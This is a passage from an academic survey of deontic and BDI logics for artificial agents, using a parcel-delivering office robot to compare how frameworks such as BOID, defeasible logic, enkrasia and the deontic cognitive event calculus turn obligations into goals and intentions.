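- The agent automatically performs whatever action is obligatory.
- It adopts every obligation as a goal.
- It adopts an obligatory action as a goal only if the action leads to a state that the agent desires.

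A robot of the first kind starts for the lift as soon as the command arrives. A robot of the second kind gains a goal, but another goal may override it, so the delivery isn't guaranteed. A robot of the third kind makes the delivery only if it gains something of its own, such as an empty shelf. In "Autonomous norm acceptance" (1998), Conte and Castelfranchi, with Frank Dignum, separated recognizing a norm from accepting it. An agent can believe that a norm exists and applies to it, and still have to decide whether to accept it.

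Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, objects to the usual BDI model because all its goals start as the agent's own desires. Duties come from outside, and an agent has to take them on as goals. The basic mechanism is goal adoption. X adopts Y's goal p when X has p as a goal relative to the belief that Y has it. X wants p "since and until" Y does. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's relative goals, with another agent's goal as the condition.

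In a footnote, Castelfranchi admits that the formula might also cover imitation, where X wants p for itself because Y wants it. He therefore suggests that X's goal should be that Y *obtain* p, which requires both that p is true and that Y believes it. On this version, a robot that has adopted its manager's goal is finished only when the parcel is on the fourth floor and the manager knows it is there.

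Adoption doesn't require benevolence. To get paid, a shopkeeper adopts the customer's goal of having bread, and partners in a joint project adopt each other's goals because they need the same result. Castelfranchi uses "adhesion" for the stronger case in which X adopts Y's goal partly because Y wants X to, as with a request or an order. He adds that an agent may decline to do what a norm requires, but declining doesn't cancel the duty.

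Traum and Allen doubt that an agent needs to adopt a goal to act on an obligation. People usually answer a stranger who asks for the time, though they share no plan with the stranger and may not care whether the stranger finds out. A politician at a press conference may have the goal of not giving the answer, but still has to respond. A model in which agents automatically adopt the questioner's goal can't describe the politician. Traum and Allen instead treat the obligation to respond as a constraint on what the agent may plan, alongside its goals.

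The dialogue manager of TRAINS, a planning assistant for rail freight, keeps a stack of pending obligations for each speaker. A request creates an obligation to accept or reject it, and only acceptance creates an obligation to do the thing requested. In each cycle, the program deals with its obligations before it acts on existing intentions. It usually does this by forming an intention to say something, and then removes the obligation from the stack before meeting it. If the program later dropped that intention while the obligation was still current, it would put the obligation back.

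This works well for conversation, where the agent can meet an obligation to reply with one sentence. Delivering a parcel takes the robot all morning, and it may have to change its route several times while the obligation stays the same, so it helps to have a goal that persists when the plan changes.

### Norms as influences on goals

Dignum and colleagues set out in 2000 to explain how norms and obligations can lead to intentions without doing so automatically. They use "norm" and "obligation" differently from most deontic logicians. Suppose everyone in an office starts work at nine. If they do so because they have just taken their children to school, that is merely a fact. If they still do so in the school holidays because it makes meetings easier to plan, it is a norm. If the firm docks an hour's pay from anyone who is late more than three times, it is an obligation. They also suggest that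 decent societies have a norm of meeting one's obligations, so the penalty isn't the only reason to comply.

Their model modifies the loop that many BDI programs run: select an event, list the plans that respond to it, choose among them, update the intentions, act, and look for new events. They add what they call deontic events. An agent may have a conditional obligation, such as to achieve φ whenever ψ holds. When ψ becomes true, "O φ" enters the queue as an event, and what follows depends on the agent's plans. An obvious plan is to achieve φ, but an unscrupulous agent might have a different one, such as leaving the country. Even for a willing agent, φ may conflict with another obligation or with something it already intends.

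The main example is Al, an agent that gathers information for others. He owes one task to Bob, his boss, and another to Chris, a colleague. He can do either task or neither, but not both. Obligations to the boss rank higher, so he does Bob's task.

Under a further norm, anyone who doesn't intend to meet an obligation should tell the person concerned. Al then has eight options, because he can also choose whether to inform each person he lets down, and his best option is to do Bob's task and tell Chris. He has to consider the duty to inform before he decides, because otherwise he might decide against Bob's task and only then discover that he can't reach Bob, which could matter more than the task itself. The modified loop therefore works out which further obligations a choice would create before the agent commits to it.

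The norm about telling people applies when φ is obligatory but the agent does not intend it (O φ ∧ ¬I φ). The axiom O φ → I φ rules this case out, so no agent would ever have occasion to follow the norm.

Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002), in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, place goals between an agent's motives and its intentions. Desires, obligations and norms all feed into a process that selects goals, and a further process decides which feasible goals the agent commits itself to as intentions. The model has no axiom from desire to intention or back. People can intend to finish a paper at the weekend without wanting to work, and they can want to insult their boss without intending to. Obligations, like desires, are one motive among several in the model, so an axiom from obligation to intention would be equally inappropriate.

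In their example, a software agent has to buy a book. Through bad timing, it owes $40 to Amazon, $35 to a seller on eBay and $28 to a broker called El Cheapo. It needs only one copy and has $50 to spend. The penalties favour paying Amazon, which charges $10 for a cancellation. The agent's norms favour eBay, because public commitments come first. Its desire to save money favours El Cheapo.

Each of the agent's three motives gives a ranking of the possible outcomes, and the agent has to combine these rankings into one. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg point out that Kenneth Arrow studied the same problem for voting, and that by his theorem no general method of combining the rankings meets five conditions that all seem reasonable. A fixed order of priority among the motives avoids this result by letting one motive override the others. A common numerical scale is more flexible, but its weights stay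 the same when circumstances change, even though $10 matters less to someone with a higher income. Dignum et al. suggest a majority rule, under which the agent picks the alternative that ranks higher on at least two of the three motives.

The rule doesn't determine where the agent should buy the book, because each motive is a reason to choose a different seller. Amazon then waives its fee and the eBay item turns out to be misdescribed, so the agent can buy from El Cheapo without doing anything wrong. This leaves open what the agent should have done if Amazon had insisted on the fee.

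Both papers also use a logic of obligation in which Ross's inference fails. In this logic, φ is obligatory only if it holds in the ideal worlds and every world with φ is better than every world without it. Burning the letter is no better than leaving it on the desk, so "mail it or burn it" isn't obligatory even when mailing it is. But goals and intentions in the 2002 model still obey K and necessitation, so an agent that makes mailing the letter its goal also has the goal of mailing or burning it.

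Neither model quite defines adoption. The 2000 paper mentions agents that haven't adopted an applicable norm, but sets them aside. The 2002 model uses the same formula, G φ, for goals that come from obligations and goals that come from desires.

### A definition, as an illustration

Cohen and Levesque's relative goals and Castelfranchi's account of adoption suggest a definition that neither of them gives. Let e again be "the parcel is on the fourth floor and it is not past noon". As a first attempt, the robot has adopted its obligation to deliver if

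B O d ∧ PG(e, O d)

The robot believes that the parcel ought to arrive by noon. The parcel's arrival is its persistent goal relative to that obligation, so the robot may drop the goal if it comes to believe that the obligation doesn't hold.

PG(e, O d) alone could be true of a robot that had never heard of the obligation, or of one that already believed there was no obligation and so could drop the goal at any moment. The belief B O d excludes both cases because beliefs are consistent.

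The results that made O φ → I φ implausible now apply only to adoption. The manager and the security office can make conflicting demands, but the robot can't adopt both if it sees the conflict, because its goals must be consistent. If it hears that the lift and the ramp are both blocked and believes that the parcel will never arrive on time, it gives up the goal. O d remains true, and after noon the robot can know that it is in breach.

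Ross's inference fails too, for a reason that has to do with persistence. Suppose the robot has adopted an obligation to mail a letter and then learns that the last post has gone. It may drop the goal. A robot with a persistent goal to mail *or burn* the letter couldn't stop there, since burning it is still possible. (On a day when the robot mails the letter without trouble, both descriptions may fit it, because nothing happens that would separate them.)

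The definition doesn't imply O d, so the robot can adopt an obligation that doesn't exist, for example if a colleague imitates the manager's voice. A designer who wants to exclude this has to add O d as a condition. The definition also doesn't imply that the robot will succeed or that it is glad to have the obligation. By realism, B O d does imply G O d, but only in the weak sense in which the robot has the "goal" that the lift works.

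A more serious gap comes from relative goals themselves, because a goal's condition need not be the agent's reason for pursuing it. Suppose the robot that wants to clear its shelf has heard the command but would carry the parcel upstairs whatever the manager said. It has B O d and PG e, and hence also PG(e, O d). It therefore meets the definition, although the obligation has nothing to do with its trip.

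To exclude the shelf-clearing robot, the definition must require that the robot would give up the goal if it came to believe ¬O d while the parcel was still on its way. Expressing this takes a model that contains every course the morning might take, rather than a single line of events. The model can then require that, on each course where the robot comes to believe ¬O d, the goal ends at that moment. The shelf-clearing robot fails this test because on some course it hears of a cancellation and keeps going. The requirement is also closer to Castelfranchi's "since and until" than PG(e, O d) is, because PG(e, O d) only *permits* the robot to stop.

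The condition is arguably too strict. A robot might have a full shelf and also take commands seriously, so that either reason would be enough to send it upstairs. It would deliver even without the command, so by this test it hasn't adopted the obligation. The difficulty is partly that the operator G records only whether a formula is a goal, not the reasons for it. A program that lists each goal with a reason could enter the delivery twice and delete the entry for the command when the manager cancels it.

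### From the adopted goal to an action

Even with the extra condition, the robot's goal is only that the parcel arrive, and a clerk could deliver it instead. We need a further assumption to conclude that the robot will act. Let r be "the robot delivers the parcel itself by noon", and suppose the robot believes that nobody else will deliver it.

1. G later e, from the adopted obligation.
2. B(later e → r), by assumption.
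3. G(later e → r), from 2 by realism.
4. G r, from 1 and 3 by K.

So the robot's own delivery is among its chosen goals. But the same derivation gave the dental patient the goal of being in pain, so that derivation can't distinguish a means from a side effect. For r to be an intention, the robot must also commit itself to r and be set to deliver knowingly. It can make that commitment relative to its goal that the parcel arrive.

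The gap is narrower when the obligation concerns the agent's own action. Castelfranchi writes the content of an adopted norm this way, as a goal of X that X do A. If the manager's command means "deliver it yourself", the persistent goal the robot forms by adopting it is already about the robot's own action. It becomes an intention once the robot's goal is to do this knowingly. How a designer words an obligation therefore determines how much the robot has to work out before it acts.

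### When the manager withdraws the command

If the manager decides at ten o'clock that the parcel can wait, the logic has to let O d change over time. Branching-time BDI logics allow this because their accessibility relations vary from one moment to the next, as La Torre and Parlato explain in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*. Rules for when an obligation starts and stops have to be added separately.

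*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) gives such rules in the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about how actions change the world. Any logic of this sort faces the frame problem, which is how to state compactly everything that an action leaves unchanged. Without a solution, a designer would need one axiom stating that a phone call doesn't cancel the deadline, another for a coffee break, and so on. In this system, whatever is obligatory stays obligatory in later situations unless something explicitly ends the obligation, as the manager's withdrawal does.

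The robot's goal depends on what it hears, however, and that may not match what the manager has done.

| What happens at ten | O d afterwards | Adopted? | Goal that the parcel arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager withdraws the command and the robot hears of it | false | no | ends |
| The manager withdraws it, but the message gets lost | false | yes | continues |
| A colleague wrongly says that the manager has withdrawn it, and the robot believes this | true | no | ends |
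| A garbled message leaves the robot unsure | true or false | no | continues |

If the message is lost, the robot arrives with a parcel that nobody wants yet, which is inconvenient but not the robot's fault. The false report is worse, because it leads the robot to return to its charger and breach an obligation it would otherwise have met.

After the garbled message, the robot no longer believes O d, so it no longer counts as having adopted the obligation. But it keeps carrying the parcel, because only believing ¬O d would release it from the goal, and it doesn't believe that either. A designer could instead let it stop as soon as it ceases to believe O d, but then any burst of static on the radio could halt a delivery. Carrying on until somebody clearly says stop seems the better default for a parcel, since the worst result is an unnecessary trip in the lift, but a robot on its way to shred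 a box of files would do better to stop and ask.

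## Which attitude wins when obligations clash with desires or earlier intentions?

An agent that takes on an obligation usually already has plans and wishes of its own. The bridge O φ → I φ gives obligations priority in every conflict, while the weaker bridges forbid certain combinations of attitudes without settling which attitude should take priority. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) resolves these conflicts with an order of priority. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the architecture is a program that combines rules of these four kinds into one consistent set of sentences, which the agent uses to make plans.

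### The procedure

A BOID rule has the form α ↪ w, "if α, then w". The rules contain no operators, so "if there is a command, the parcel arrives" is an obligation and not a prediction because it is in the program's list of obligation rules. A rule without a condition has ⊤ ("always true") on the left. The program builds a set of sentences, E, as follows.

1. Put the agent's observations into E. No rule can override them.
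2. Find the rules that can fire. A rule α ↪ w can fire if α follows from E and neither w nor ¬w does.
3. Fire the one with the highest priority, which adds w to E along with everything that now follows logically.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rule can fire.

As long as the observations are consistent, E stays consistent, because a rule whose conclusion contradicts E can't fire. (The requirement that w not already follow from E comes from Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*. The 2001 definition omits it, so that, read literally, the program would fire its top rule forever.)

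An agent type is an order of priority in which all the rules of one attitude come before all the rules of the next. Its name lists the attitudes in that order, so a BIOD agent puts beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. BOID therefore names both one agent type and the whole architecture.

### Three orders for one morning

Suppose the parcel robot decided yesterday to sort the mail room this morning. It also wants to keep notices of delay off its record. At nine the manager's command arrives. As before, d is "the parcel arrives by noon" and n is "the robot sends a notice of delay". Let c be "the manager's command is in force" and s be "the robot sorts the mail room this morning".

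| Rule | Attitude | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| B1: s ↪ ¬d | belief | sorting leaves no time to deliver by noon |
| B2: d ↪ ¬s | belief | delivering leaves no time to sort |
| O1: c ↪ d | obligation | given the command, the parcel ought to arrive by noon |
| O2: ¬d ↪ n | obligation | if it won't, the robot ought to send a notice |
| I1: ⊤ ↪ s | earlier intention | the robot is going to sort the mail room |
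| D1: ⊤ ↪ ¬n | desire | the robot wants to send no notice |

The only observation is c. Here is the calculation for three agent types.

| Step | Social (BOID) | Earlier intentions first (BIOD) | Selfish (BDIO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O1 adds d | I1 adds s | D1 adds ¬n |
| 2 | B2 adds ¬s | B1 adds ¬d | I1 adds s |
| 3 | ¬s blocks I1 | ¬d blocks O1 | B1 adds ¬d |
| 4 | D1 adds ¬n | O2 adds n | ¬d blocks O1 |
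| 5 | nothing left to fire | n blocks D1 | ¬n blocks O2 |
| Result | c, d, ¬s, ¬n | c, s, ¬d, n | c, s, ¬d, ¬n |

The BOID robot delivers the parcel. The BIOD and BDIO robots sort the mail room, but only the BIOD robot sends a notice about the parcel.

Among the other orders that start with B, BODI gives the same result as BOID, and BIDO gives the same result as BDIO. Surprisingly, the robot still delivers on time under BDOI, even though that order is a selfish type. It adopts its desire to send no notice first, then applies O1 before I1. The desire doesn't prevent delivery, because a robot that delivers on time has no notice to send.

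The procedure also gives a reason for each goal, which the formulas O d, B O d and G d could not. If the program logs which rule added d, the log shows O1 for a robot acting on the command and a desire rule for a robot clearing its shelf. The log is less reliable when both reasons are present. Suppose the robot has no sorting to do that day and has a desire rule ⊤ ↪ d because its shelf is full. A social robot logs the obligation, while a selfish one logs the desire and never fires O1 because d is already in E. Yet both robots would have delivered without the command. The log records only the higher-ranked sufficient reason, so it doesn't show what the robot would have done without that reason.

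### Why social agents still breach obligations

Four attitudes can be ranked in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues keep the six rankings that put beliefs first and call agents with those rankings realistic. Suppose the robot learns that the lift and the ramp are both blocked, which gives it the belief rule ⊤ ↪ ¬d. A realistic robot adds ¬d before it considers its obligations, so O1 can't fire, and a social one then sends the notice. If a robot ranked obligations above beliefs, it would add d first, the belief rule could no longer fire, and the robot would conclude from its obligation that the parcel will arrive.

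In BOID, an obligation rule remains in place even when it is overridden. A belief that the obligation can't be met outranks it, and Broersen and colleagues describe such a clash as a violation. In the last section, by contrast, the bridge O φ → I φ together with a realism constraint made an obligation disappear as soon as the agent believed it couldn't be met.

An agent is social if its obligations outrank its desires, as in BOID, BODI and BIOD. The BIOD robot is therefore social even though it misses the deadline. Broersen and colleagues defend ranking intentions above obligations with Bratman's point that intentions exist to bring stability. If someone intends to go to the cinema and is then obliged to visit her mother, she goes to the cinema unless she reconsiders. The order of priority doesn't determine when to reconsider.

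The timing of an obligation also matters. Each round's result supplies the earlier intentions for the next, so an obligation that the robot acts on at nine has become an intention by ten. A BIOD robot with nothing planned at nine accepts the delivery and then puts it ahead of any conflicting obligation that arises later in the morning. This is a plausible picture of adoption, but Broersen and colleagues leave open how the program stores the new intention. If it stores ⊤ ↪ d, the robot keeps carrying the parcel after the manager has cancelled the command. If it stores c ↪ d, the intention lapses with the command, much like Cohen and Levesque's relative goals.

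A designer can also leave part of the order open. If obligations and intentions rank equally, the program builds two sets, which are the first two results in the table. An added component picks one and passes it to the planner. If the planner finds no way to carry it out, the component sends the next best. The program completes each set before choosing because an agent like Al has to consider the duty to tell Bob before deciding to let him down. Broersen and colleagues list several ways of choosing, including at random, and concede that all have drawbacks.

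### A high rank does not guarantee a win

One of BOID's designers has since collected cases in which it goes wrong. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, calls the procedure greedy, since at each step it fires the best rule available and never looks ahead. His example, adapted from Jörg Hansen, has four rules:

- You intend to go to the party.
- Given that you go, you ought to drink with your friends.
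- Given that you go, you would like to take the car and drive.
- Your intention is not to drink whenever you are driving.

In a BIOD agent, intentions outrank obligations and desires. The agent first adds the party. The intention not to drink can't fire yet, because the agent has not yet concluded that it will drive. So the obligation fires and the agent drinks, and then the desire fires and the agent drives. By then it is too late for the intention not to drink to fire. The agent therefore violates that intention, even though it outranks both the obligation and the desire.

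Beliefs can lose in the same way. If we delete B1 from the parcel robot's rules and keep B2, the BIOD robot adds s, then d, and B2 can't fire because s is already there. The robot plans to both sort and deliver, though it believes that delivering leaves no time to sort, and it still counts as realistic. BOID doesn't derive "if s, then not d" from "if d, then not s", so the designer has to include both rules.

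Broersen suspects that the trouble lies in treating all rules alike when they have different directions of fit. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match desires, intentions and obligations. For example, some economists predict inflation and others deflation, and either would bring a downturn. A student wants to study in Amsterdam and also in Utrecht, and it will be hard to find a house in either city. BOID handles both cases identically, with two possible sets that share a conclusion. But the economists' disagreement gives us reason to doubt both predictions and therefore the downturn, while the student's indecision gives us no reason to doubt that a house will be hard to find.

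### Obligations and intentions in defeasible logic

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo (2008), in *BIO Logical Agents*, rebuild BOID in defeasible logic, where a rule supports its conclusion unless a rule for the opposite conclusion defeats it. Their logic has rules for beliefs, obligations and intentions, and the conclusions of these rules carry an operator, unlike those in BOID. The robot derives O d from c and the obligation rule c ⇒ d, and I s from an intention rule. It keeps both conclusions, so if it sorts the mail room all morning, it still has the obligation it is neglecting.

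Two relations link the operators. *Conversion* lets a rule of one kind yield conclusions of another. For example, if an agent has a belief rule that going to Madrid means going to Spain, and it has the goal of going to Madrid, then it also has the goal of going to Spain. *Conflict* specifies which kind of rule prevails. In a realistic agent, beliefs prevail over intentions. In a social agent, obligations also prevail over intentions, so the agent never knowingly commits itself to anything forbidden.

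Governatori and Rotolo conclude that this notion of a social agent either requires more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks. For example, the robot might intend to sort the mail room and to recharge. It has time to deliver after either job but not after both, so it has the belief rule s, k ⇒ ¬d, where k is "the robot recharges". By conversion, the intentions I s and I k yield I ¬d. The obligation O d defeats that conclusion, so the robot doesn't intend to miss the deadline. But O d doesn't defeat I s or I k, so the robot does both jobs and misses the deadline. It still counts as social because it didn't intend to miss the deadline.

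To do better, the robot must give up one of the two intentions, and no rule determines which. Forty intentions would allow over a trillion possible selections, and dropping an intention can revive a rule that it had been defeating. Governatori and Rotolo prove that deciding whether an agent can become social again by revising its intentions is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This is no obstacle for an office robot with five errands, but it would be for a system that schedules a warehouse.

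### One ranked list of outcomes

BOID takes desires and intentions as separate inputs. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive them all from ranked lists of acceptable outcomes. Suppose the robot's list for a free morning is

recharge ⊙ sort the mail room ⊙ deliver the parcel

where ⊙ means "or, failing that". The robot believes that its charging dock is broken, and stocktaking makes it forbidden to sort.

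- Every outcome on the list is a desire.
- The robot's goal is to recharge, because that comes first.
- Its intention is to sort the mail room, the first outcome that its beliefs don't exclude.
- Its *social intention* is to deliver the parcel, the first outcome that neither its beliefs nor its obligations exclude.

The logic yields both the intention and the social intention, and the agent or its designer decides whether to comply. Here the robot intends something that isn't its goal, contrary to the usual view that an intention is a goal plus commitment.

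Obligations can also be written as ordered lists. The rule "given the command, d ⊙ n" makes it obligatory to deliver on time and, failing that, to send a notice. This is a compact way to write the rules that caused trouble in Chisholm's paradox. However, the definition moves on to n as soon as the agent can establish that it has no proof of d, so a robot that ran the rule at nine o'clock would already be obliged to send the manager a notice of delay. The designer has to keep the rule from running until noon.

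Governatori and colleagues prove that the time to compute all these attitudes grows only linearly with the size of the rule set. They achieve this by choosing whichever of the two options above takes less computation. The robot that intends both to sort and to recharge has both as social intentions, and only the missed deadline is excluded.

In this logic an obligation can rule out an outcome but can't by itself make one acceptable to the robot. If delivery isn't already an acceptable outcome, O d only rules out a social intention *not* to deliver, like the weak bridge O φ → ¬I ¬φ. A designer who wants the robot to adopt obligations as goals can add a rule for this, because the condition of an outcome rule may contain operators. The rule "if O d, then d is an acceptable outcome" makes delivery acceptable for as long as the robot can derive the obligation, and its condition records the reason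 for the goal.

### Reasoning back from purposes

*BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) revises the original architecture to deal with two faults. One is a form of wishful thinking that ranking beliefs first doesn't prevent. Suppose the robot believes that the parcel can only arrive by noon if the lift works, written d ↪ l. A BOID robot adds d because of the command, and the belief rule then adds l. The robot has concluded that the lift works from the fact that it has to deliver a parcel.

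BOID* therefore has rules that work backwards from a purpose to what it requires. One such rule is "In order for the parcel to arrive, the lift must work", which makes l (the lift works) a condition to check rather than a conclusion. Unless the robot already believes the lift is broken, it forms a conditional intention to deliver the parcel if the lift works. This intention becomes a goal once the robot has grounds to believe l.

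If the robot does believe that the lift is broken, BOID* gives it the intention *not* to deliver if the lift isn't working. Pandžić and colleagues introduce this kind of intention with the example of someone who wants decaf coffee and learns that there isn't any. The intention seems harmless in that case, but it is odd when the robot has an obligation to deliver, because a robot that can't deliver should give up trying without acquiring an intention to breach its duty.

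The other fault is that BOID's priorities come without reasons. An agent on its way to lunch with a friend, as promised, sees a child drowning. BOID gets the right answer if somebody has ranked the rule about drowning children above the rule about promises. In BOID*, the agent traces each action back to a purpose: it would meet the friend in order not to break promises, and help the child in order to save a life. The ranking applies to the purposes. Saving a life comes first, so the agent forms an intention to help and demotes its earlier intention to go to lunch, which it does by setting that rule's priority to 0. (The definitions need a repair here. When BOID* generates goals, it fires the rule with the *lowest* number first, so a priority of 0 would promote the lunch.)

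This lets a more important duty override an earlier intention, which the BIOD robot couldn't do. It also saves work, because a few ranked purposes can cover many rules. But somebody still has to rank the purposes.

### Is a fixed order too crude?

The obvious objection to agent types is that no one follows the same one in every case. A sensible robot would put off sorting the mail room to deliver an urgent parcel but not to straighten the pictures, although both are obligations. Dastani and van der Torre accept that an agent may prefer some obligations to some desires and other desires to other obligations. They answer that a designer can split each attitude into parts, such as urgent and trivial obligations, and rank the parts. This handles the parcel and the pictures, but if the splitting goes far enough, every rule has its own rank and the four-letter type can no longer be used to predict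 how the robot will behave.

*Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running language-model agents. An experimental module in the system splits norms into 14 levels, from ethical norms at the top through legal, professional and safety norms down to aesthetic ones. Within a level, what is required outranks what merely ought to be. The module gives no weight to norms that require the impossible, which resembles BOID's realism.

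Another alternative to a fixed order is to let the agent change it. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) builds on three modes that Harders and Inclezan proposed. In safe mode, an agent prefers actions it knows to be permitted. In normal mode, it prioritizes a short plan over known permission. It performs no forbidden actions in either of these modes. In risky mode, it ignores the rules but doesn't try to break them.

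A ranking, however fine, doesn't let several weaker reasons together outweigh a stronger one. Suppose the robot can either deliver the parcel or bring up three letters, all of them due at noon, and the parcel ranks above each letter. Under any fixed ranking the robot delivers the parcel, even if there are three hundred letters. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) gives each norm a weight and has the agent keep the total weight of its violations low. If the parcel has a weight of five and each letter a weight of two, the robot brings up the letters. The notice of delay needs no special treatment, because being late without giving notice violates two norms instead of one, so the total weight is higher whatever the individual weights are.

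The designer must also choose the weights, which takes care when several norms interact. Weights allow any norm to be overridden if enough is at stake on the other side. This is acceptable for errands such as delivering parcels and letters, but less so for a rule against running people over in the corridor. A designer would probably want that rule at the top of a fixed order, with weights used only for the errands below it.

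## Does believing that one ought to act commit one to intending to act?

A robot might believe that it ought to deliver a parcel but not intend to, however finely its designer ranks or weighs its rules. Many philosophers think this combination is irrational. Under the principle of enkrasia, named after a Greek word for self-control, rationality requires an agent to intend what it believes it ought to do.

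The axiom B O φ → I φ is stronger than a requirement of rationality. An agent can breach such a requirement, but the axiom makes it impossible to believe that one ought to do something without intending to do it. Both views have defenders, as Marra (2019) explains in *Deontic Modality in Rationality and Reasoning*. For Allan Gibbard, thinking that one ought to do something amounts, roughly, to planning to do it, so nobody can think it without the plan. John Broome holds that people can, but that they are then irrational. Marra's example is someone who believes that she ought to repay a friend but decides to spend all her money at the cinema. Such a person seems possible, even though something seems wrong with her.

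### Which oughts count

Enkrasia doesn't cover every sentence with "ought" in it. Klein and Marra (2020), in *From Oughts to Goals*, take three restrictions from Broome.

The agent must believe the ought. A robot that never got the manager's message isn't irrational for staying on its charger.

The ought must be normative, meaning it concerns something like morality, law or prudence. "Ought" can also express an expectation. A robot that believes the lift ought to be here by now doesn't have to form any intention about it.

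Finally, the agent must regard fulfilling the ought as its own job. Someone who believes "I ought to get a punishment" needn't plan to get one, because punishing people is somebody else's job. Likewise, the robot can believe that it ought to have a monthly inspection and leave the arrangements to a technician. O d is ambiguous because "the parcel ought to arrive by noon" doesn't specify whose job the delivery is.

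Broome also suggests that forming the intention must be able to affect whether the thing happens, a restriction that Klein and Marra set aside.

### Form the intention or give up the belief?

Let Rat φ mean "rationality requires that φ". Enkrasia then has two readings.

- Narrow scope: B O φ → Rat I φ
- Wide scope: Rat (B O φ → I φ)

On the narrow reading, an agent that believes it ought to act must form the intention to act. On the wide reading, it must not hold the belief without the intention, so it can either form the intention or give up the belief. Broome defends the wide reading and Niko Kolodny the narrow one, while Sam Shpall has proposed a view between them.

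Suppose a prankster convinces the robot that it ought to drop the parcel down the stairwell. On the narrow reading, rationality now requires the robot to intend to drop it, so a foolish belief is enough to create the requirement. The wide reading avoids this because the robot may give up the belief instead. But the wide reading looks too lenient, because a robot that would rather recharge could satisfy the requirement by deleting its belief that it ought to deliver, even though the manager's command is still in its log.

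A defender of the wide reading can reply that deleting the belief breaches a different requirement, that beliefs fit the evidence. If Rat obeys K, the two requirements combine:

1. Rat (B O d → I d), by wide-scope enkrasia.
2. Rat B O d, because the command is in the log.
3. Rat I d, from 1 and 2 by K.

So the readings give the same answer when the agent has compelling evidence for the obligation, but different answers about the prankster's rule if the robot had no good reason to believe it.

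An agent that satisfies the axiom B O φ → I φ satisfies both readings, so the axiom doesn't settle the dispute. A programmer has to settle it by deciding what the program changes when the agent has the belief but not the intention. The two systems below take oughts as input and produce intentions or goals as output, and neither removes a belief because an intention is missing. In practice this favours the narrow reading, although Klein and Marra consider their logic largely independent of the dispute.

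### A strict rule

Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute developed the deontic cognitive event calculus for machines that reason about ethics. It builds on the event calculus, a logic for stating which events happen when and which conditions they start or end. Their calculus adds operators for perception, knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. Each operator takes an agent and a time, so B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t. The obligation operator also takes a condition, and O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at t, if φ holds, a ought to bring about χ.

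The calculus in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) defines each operator by the rules for deriving formulas that contain it, not by possible worlds. Agents still know and believe whatever they could prove from what they already know and believe. But none of the rules listed in the paper extends an intention to its logical consequences, so Ross's paradox doesn't carry over to intentions.

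A theorem prover called ShadowProver does the reasoning. It can't treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic allows the substitution of "Moe" for "the owner of the knife", which would lead to the false conclusion that the agent knows Moe is the killer. ShadowProver therefore replaces each formula that begins with an operator such as "knows" with a single letter, runs an ordinary prover on the result, applies the special rules for the operators, and repeats.

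The rule that matters for enkrasia is R14:

From B(a, t, φ), O(a, t, φ, χ) and B(a, t, O(a\*, t, φ, χ)), infer K(a, t, I(a\*, t, χ)).

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a rule for obligations that hold under a condition. If an agent has such an obligation, and believes both that the condition holds and that it has the obligation, then it knows that it intends to fulfil the obligation. They apply the rule to an agent that ought to save two people from a runaway trolley, and derive the agent's intention that neither of them die.

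The star marks the agent's way of thinking of itself as "I". *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) explains it with a story from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn bag. He did nothing about his own bag until he realized that he was that shopper. Similarly, a robot might believe that the robot on the ground floor ought to deliver the parcel, but not realize that it is that robot. R14 doesn't apply in that case, which captures part of Broome's third restriction.

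### The robot that cannot fail

Let a be the parcel robot and c "the manager's command is in force". Let r again be "the robot delivers the parcel itself by noon". The derivation uses R14 and three other rules: agents know what they perceive (R1), whatever an agent knows is true (R4), and an agent that intends something perceives it happening at the later time (R13).

1. B(a, nine, c), by assumption.
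2. O(a, nine, c, r), by assumption.
3. B(a, nine, O(a\*, nine, c, r)), by assumption.
4. K(a, nine, I(a\*, nine, r)), from 1, 2 and 3 by R14.
5. I(a, nine, r), from 4 by R4.
6. P(a, noon, r), from 5 by R13.
7. K(a, noon, r), from 6 by R1.
8. r, from 7 by R4.

Line 5 is the intention, and line 8 states that the robot has delivered the parcel. (Line 1 takes some trust for granted, since the calculus's rule for communication, R12, gives the robot only a belief about what the manager believes.)

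In the calculus, the robot can fail to meet an obligation only if it doesn't know about the obligation, because lines 1 and 3 are then unavailable. But the robot that sets off at nine and finds the lift out of order satisfies all three assumptions and still doesn't deliver, so the calculus can't describe this case without contradiction.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* that R13 leaves out agents that might fail to carry out their intentions. Their own system makes the problem worse because it also has the axiom that an action doesn't happen if the agent can't perform it. Together with line 8, this axiom implies that the robot can deliver. If it could only deliver with a working lift, the robot could derive from its own duty that the lift works, which is the wishful thinking that BOID\*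 was meant to eliminate.

In Bello and colleagues' system, an agent that intends an action performs it unless it is busy performing a different one. In their simulation, a hacker's virus takes control of a robot whenever the robot forms the intention to help a wounded comrade, and makes it attack the comrade instead, so the intention to help fails. A second version of the robot monitors its own actions and stops the attack. The exception for busy agents covers the hijacked robot, but not a robot that is waiting in front of a broken lift with nothing else to do. Bello and colleagues also keep R13 in their list of rules, and by R13 the hijacked robot would perceive itself helping.

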